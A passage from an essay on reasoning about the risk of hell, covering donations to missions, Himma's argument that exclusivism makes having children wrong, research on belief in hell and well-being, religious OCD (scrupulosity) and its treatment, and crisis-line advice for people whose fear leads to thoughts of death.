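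If a donation has a 1 in 100 chance of turning one uncommitted person into a sincere Christian, it prevents an expected loss of 199 units. A donor who cares about strangers should compare that with what else the money could do. Even on the donor's own figures, giving the same amount to a hospital is better if it would certainly spare patients 300 thoroughly miserable days. If it would spare them only 50, giving to the mission is better.

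The figures don't account for an objection about honesty. In the example, the doubter's total credence in Christianity, including its lenient forms, is 4%. She would be paying missionaries to teach as certain something she thinks is 96% likely to be false. Some converts will lose friends or marriages over their new faith, without knowing that the donor behind the mission was hedging.

She could partly answer this objection by paying for accurate translations or public debates between the religions, which help people judge for themselves. But people who hear a message and reject it might still be worse off than if they had never heard it. She could also support religious charities' relief work, which does good whatever people conclude about hell.

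### Does a risk of hell count against having children?

The philosopher Kenneth Himma applied the worry about other people's damnation to parents in *Birth as a Grave Misfortune* (2010), and answered a critic in *The Ethics of Subjecting a Child to the Risk of Eternal Torment* (2016). He argues that people can't consistently accept all four of these claims:

1. Only people with a saving Christian faith escape hell.
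2. Hell is eternal torment, worse than anything in this world.
3. It is wrong to conceive a child who has a high enough chance of severe harm for as long as she exists.
4. Having children is normally permissible.

If the first two claims are true, about two-thirds of the world's people are heading for hell, since only about a third are Christians. The third claim would then imply that it is wrong to have children. Himma thinks the most reasonable response is to give up exclusivism or the traditional view of hell, rather than to accept that conclusion.

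To support the third claim, he imagines that God announces from the sky that any child a couple conceives in the next two weeks will be kidnapped and tortured. It seems clear that the couple should wait.

Bawulski (2013), whose objections Himma quotes, replies that people go to hell because of sin, not birth, and that their punishment is just. In response, Himma imagines a couple who know that a child conceived in a certain fortnight would freely commit crimes and spend most of his life in a terrible prison. He thinks they too should wait to conceive, even if the child would deserve the sentence. This answer is persuasive on this narrow point, because parents can care about what happens to their child even when he is to blame for it.

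Bawulski also argues that the worldwide proportion of Christians is nearly irrelevant to devout parents, whose children are much more likely to share their faith. Himma cites a study in which about 82% of adolescents with religious parents were as active and committed as their parents. This leaves a risk of about 18%, close to the 1 in 6 chance of dying in Russian roulette with one bullet. He wouldn't play that game for any prize, but he would play at odds of 5,999,999,999 to 1 in his favour.

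A sceptic's figures fall between those two games. With credences of 2% and 1%, a child brought up as a Christian would have about a 1.4% risk from the exclusivist hells, if 82% of such children stay Christian and the rest end up with no religion. She can't tell from Himma's examples whether that is too high. Parents already accept small risks of dreadful illness for their children, and few people think this is wrong. She would also have to count the good in the child's life, including any chance of heaven.

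*Be Fruitful, but Do Not Multiply* drops the assumption of exclusivism and uses maximin, a rule that compares only the worst possible result of each choice. In its example, hell counts as −1,000 for the child, heaven as 1,000, and childlessness as −10 for the parents. The worst result of having a child is −1,000, so under maximin the couple should not have one, however small the chance of hell. By expected value, they should have a child if the chance of heaven is above 49.5%.

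The case for maximin here is that nobody knows the probabilities and that hell is so much worse than childlessness. But the rule ignores heaven, and it would give the same answer even if the chance of hell were one in a trillion. The paper doesn't recommend maximin for every decision parents make, so critics can ask why they should accept it for the decision to have children. The argument also fails if universalism is true, since no child would then stay in hell forever.

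For a sceptic, the more useful lesson is the one Himma draws, that exclusivism combined with eternal torment conflicts with ordinary moral beliefs. This conflict is another reason to lower *c*. His principle applies only to conceiving a child and doesn't count against continuing any life that has already begun.

### When worry is useful

Fear of hell can help if it makes a person look into a question she has been avoiding. Once she has decided what to do, more fear doesn't make hell less likely, and it makes her present life worse.

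Suppose worrying makes her life worse by a tenth of a unit a day. Over forty years that adds up to 1,460 units, more than 14 times the burden of practising a religion. She can use an expected loss of 20,000 units to compare choices, but not to decide how frightened to be. Similarly, a sensible driver wears a seat belt because crashes kill people, then concentrates on driving instead of dwelling on the danger.

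The evidence on how belief in hell affects people is limited. *The Emotional Toll of Hell* (Shariff and Aknin, 2014) reports three studies. The first two, which compared countries and then individuals, found that belief in heaven was associated with greater happiness and life satisfaction, and belief in hell with less. The third was a priming experiment, which brings an idea to people's minds and measures its effect. Its results suggested that the difference came mainly from the negative emotional effect of belief in hell.

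The first two studies can't show whether belief in hell makes people unhappy, because unhappy people may find hell easier to believe in. The experiment is better evidence that thinking about hell makes people feel worse, but a brief reminder may have little in common with years of belief. None of these studies shows how a 2% credence in hell would affect someone. *The Relationship Between Religious/Spiritual Beliefs and Subjective Well-Being* (2022) notes that only a few studies look at specific beliefs such as hell, while research on religion in general is extensive.

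More recent research gives a convert little reason to expect to become happier. According to *The effectiveness of religion*, Joshanloo (2021) found in a 20-year study that more religious Americans were more satisfied with life on average, but that people didn't reliably become more satisfied after becoming more religious. Prati (2024) found that becoming more religious had almost no effect on mental health in a large German panel. This counts against Pascal's promise that the convert will gain even in this life.

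*Religiosity and Mental Health* (2020) reports that, in a survey of 1,795 people, converts had about 4.3 times the odds of anxiety symptoms and 4.4 times the odds of obsessive-compulsive symptoms compared with people who had never been religious. For people who had always been religious, the figures were about 1.3 and 1.6. The survey included just 60 converts, so the estimates are rough, and the true figure for anxiety could plausibly be anywhere from 2.5 to 7.3. Anxious people may also be more likely to convert, which could explain some of the difference. Still, someone who is already frightened shouldn't assume that conversion will calm her.

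### Scrupulosity and its treatment

For some people, fear of hell is part of an illness. In obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), unwanted thoughts keep returning and cause anxiety, which the person tries to relieve by repeating certain acts. Clinicians call the religious form scrupulosity. A person with it may confess the same sin many times, or repeat a prayer until it feels right. *Obsessive–Compulsive Disorder with a Religious Focus* (2024) puts the lifetime prevalence of OCD as a whole at 1–3%, and its usual onset between about 18 and 29.

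The hell argument justifies these rituals only if an extra prayer lowers the risk of damnation, and neither Christianity nor Islam teaches that salvation depends on repeating a prayer until the anxiety stops. Still, one more prayer always appears worthwhile, because the chance of damnation never reaches zero and the loss is enormous.

The standard treatment is exposure and response prevention. With a therapist's help, the person faces a feared thought or situation without performing the usual ritual, and with practice she learns that she can bear the anxiety. *From Doubt to Direction* (2025), which is about children, calls this the gold standard for scrupulosity and recommends using it as often and as intensively as for other kinds of OCD. The paper also advises therapists to work closely with families and religious leaders, because it can be hard to tell a religious practice from a compulsion.

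Researchers know little about how clergy respond to people with scrupulosity. Thompson (2026) explored this question in *A Study of the Experience and Understanding of Religious Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* by interviewing six people in Christian ministry in the UK. That sample is too small to show what most clergy would do, so a person with scrupulosity should see a clinician as well as a priest or imam.

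The advice to study first doesn't apply to someone in this condition. Rereading arguments about hell can become another ritual, in which each answer brings relief for an hour and then a new doubt. Repeatedly checking the news for signs of AI-driven suffering can become one too. People caught in either ritual should get treatment before they try to settle the question, and the calculations above don't require them to settle it this month.

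### If the fear leads to thoughts of death

Some people distressed about hell or s-risks have asked whether death would be an escape. There is no good reason to think it would be, because nobody knows what happens after death.

Anyone who has such thoughts should seek help now, by calling the local emergency number or a crisis line, or by telling someone they trust and staying with that person. People in the United States and Canada can call or text 988 at any hour, and people in the UK and Ireland can call Samaritans on 116 123. They can ask for help without first working out whether hell exists, and fear this severe often eases with treatment.
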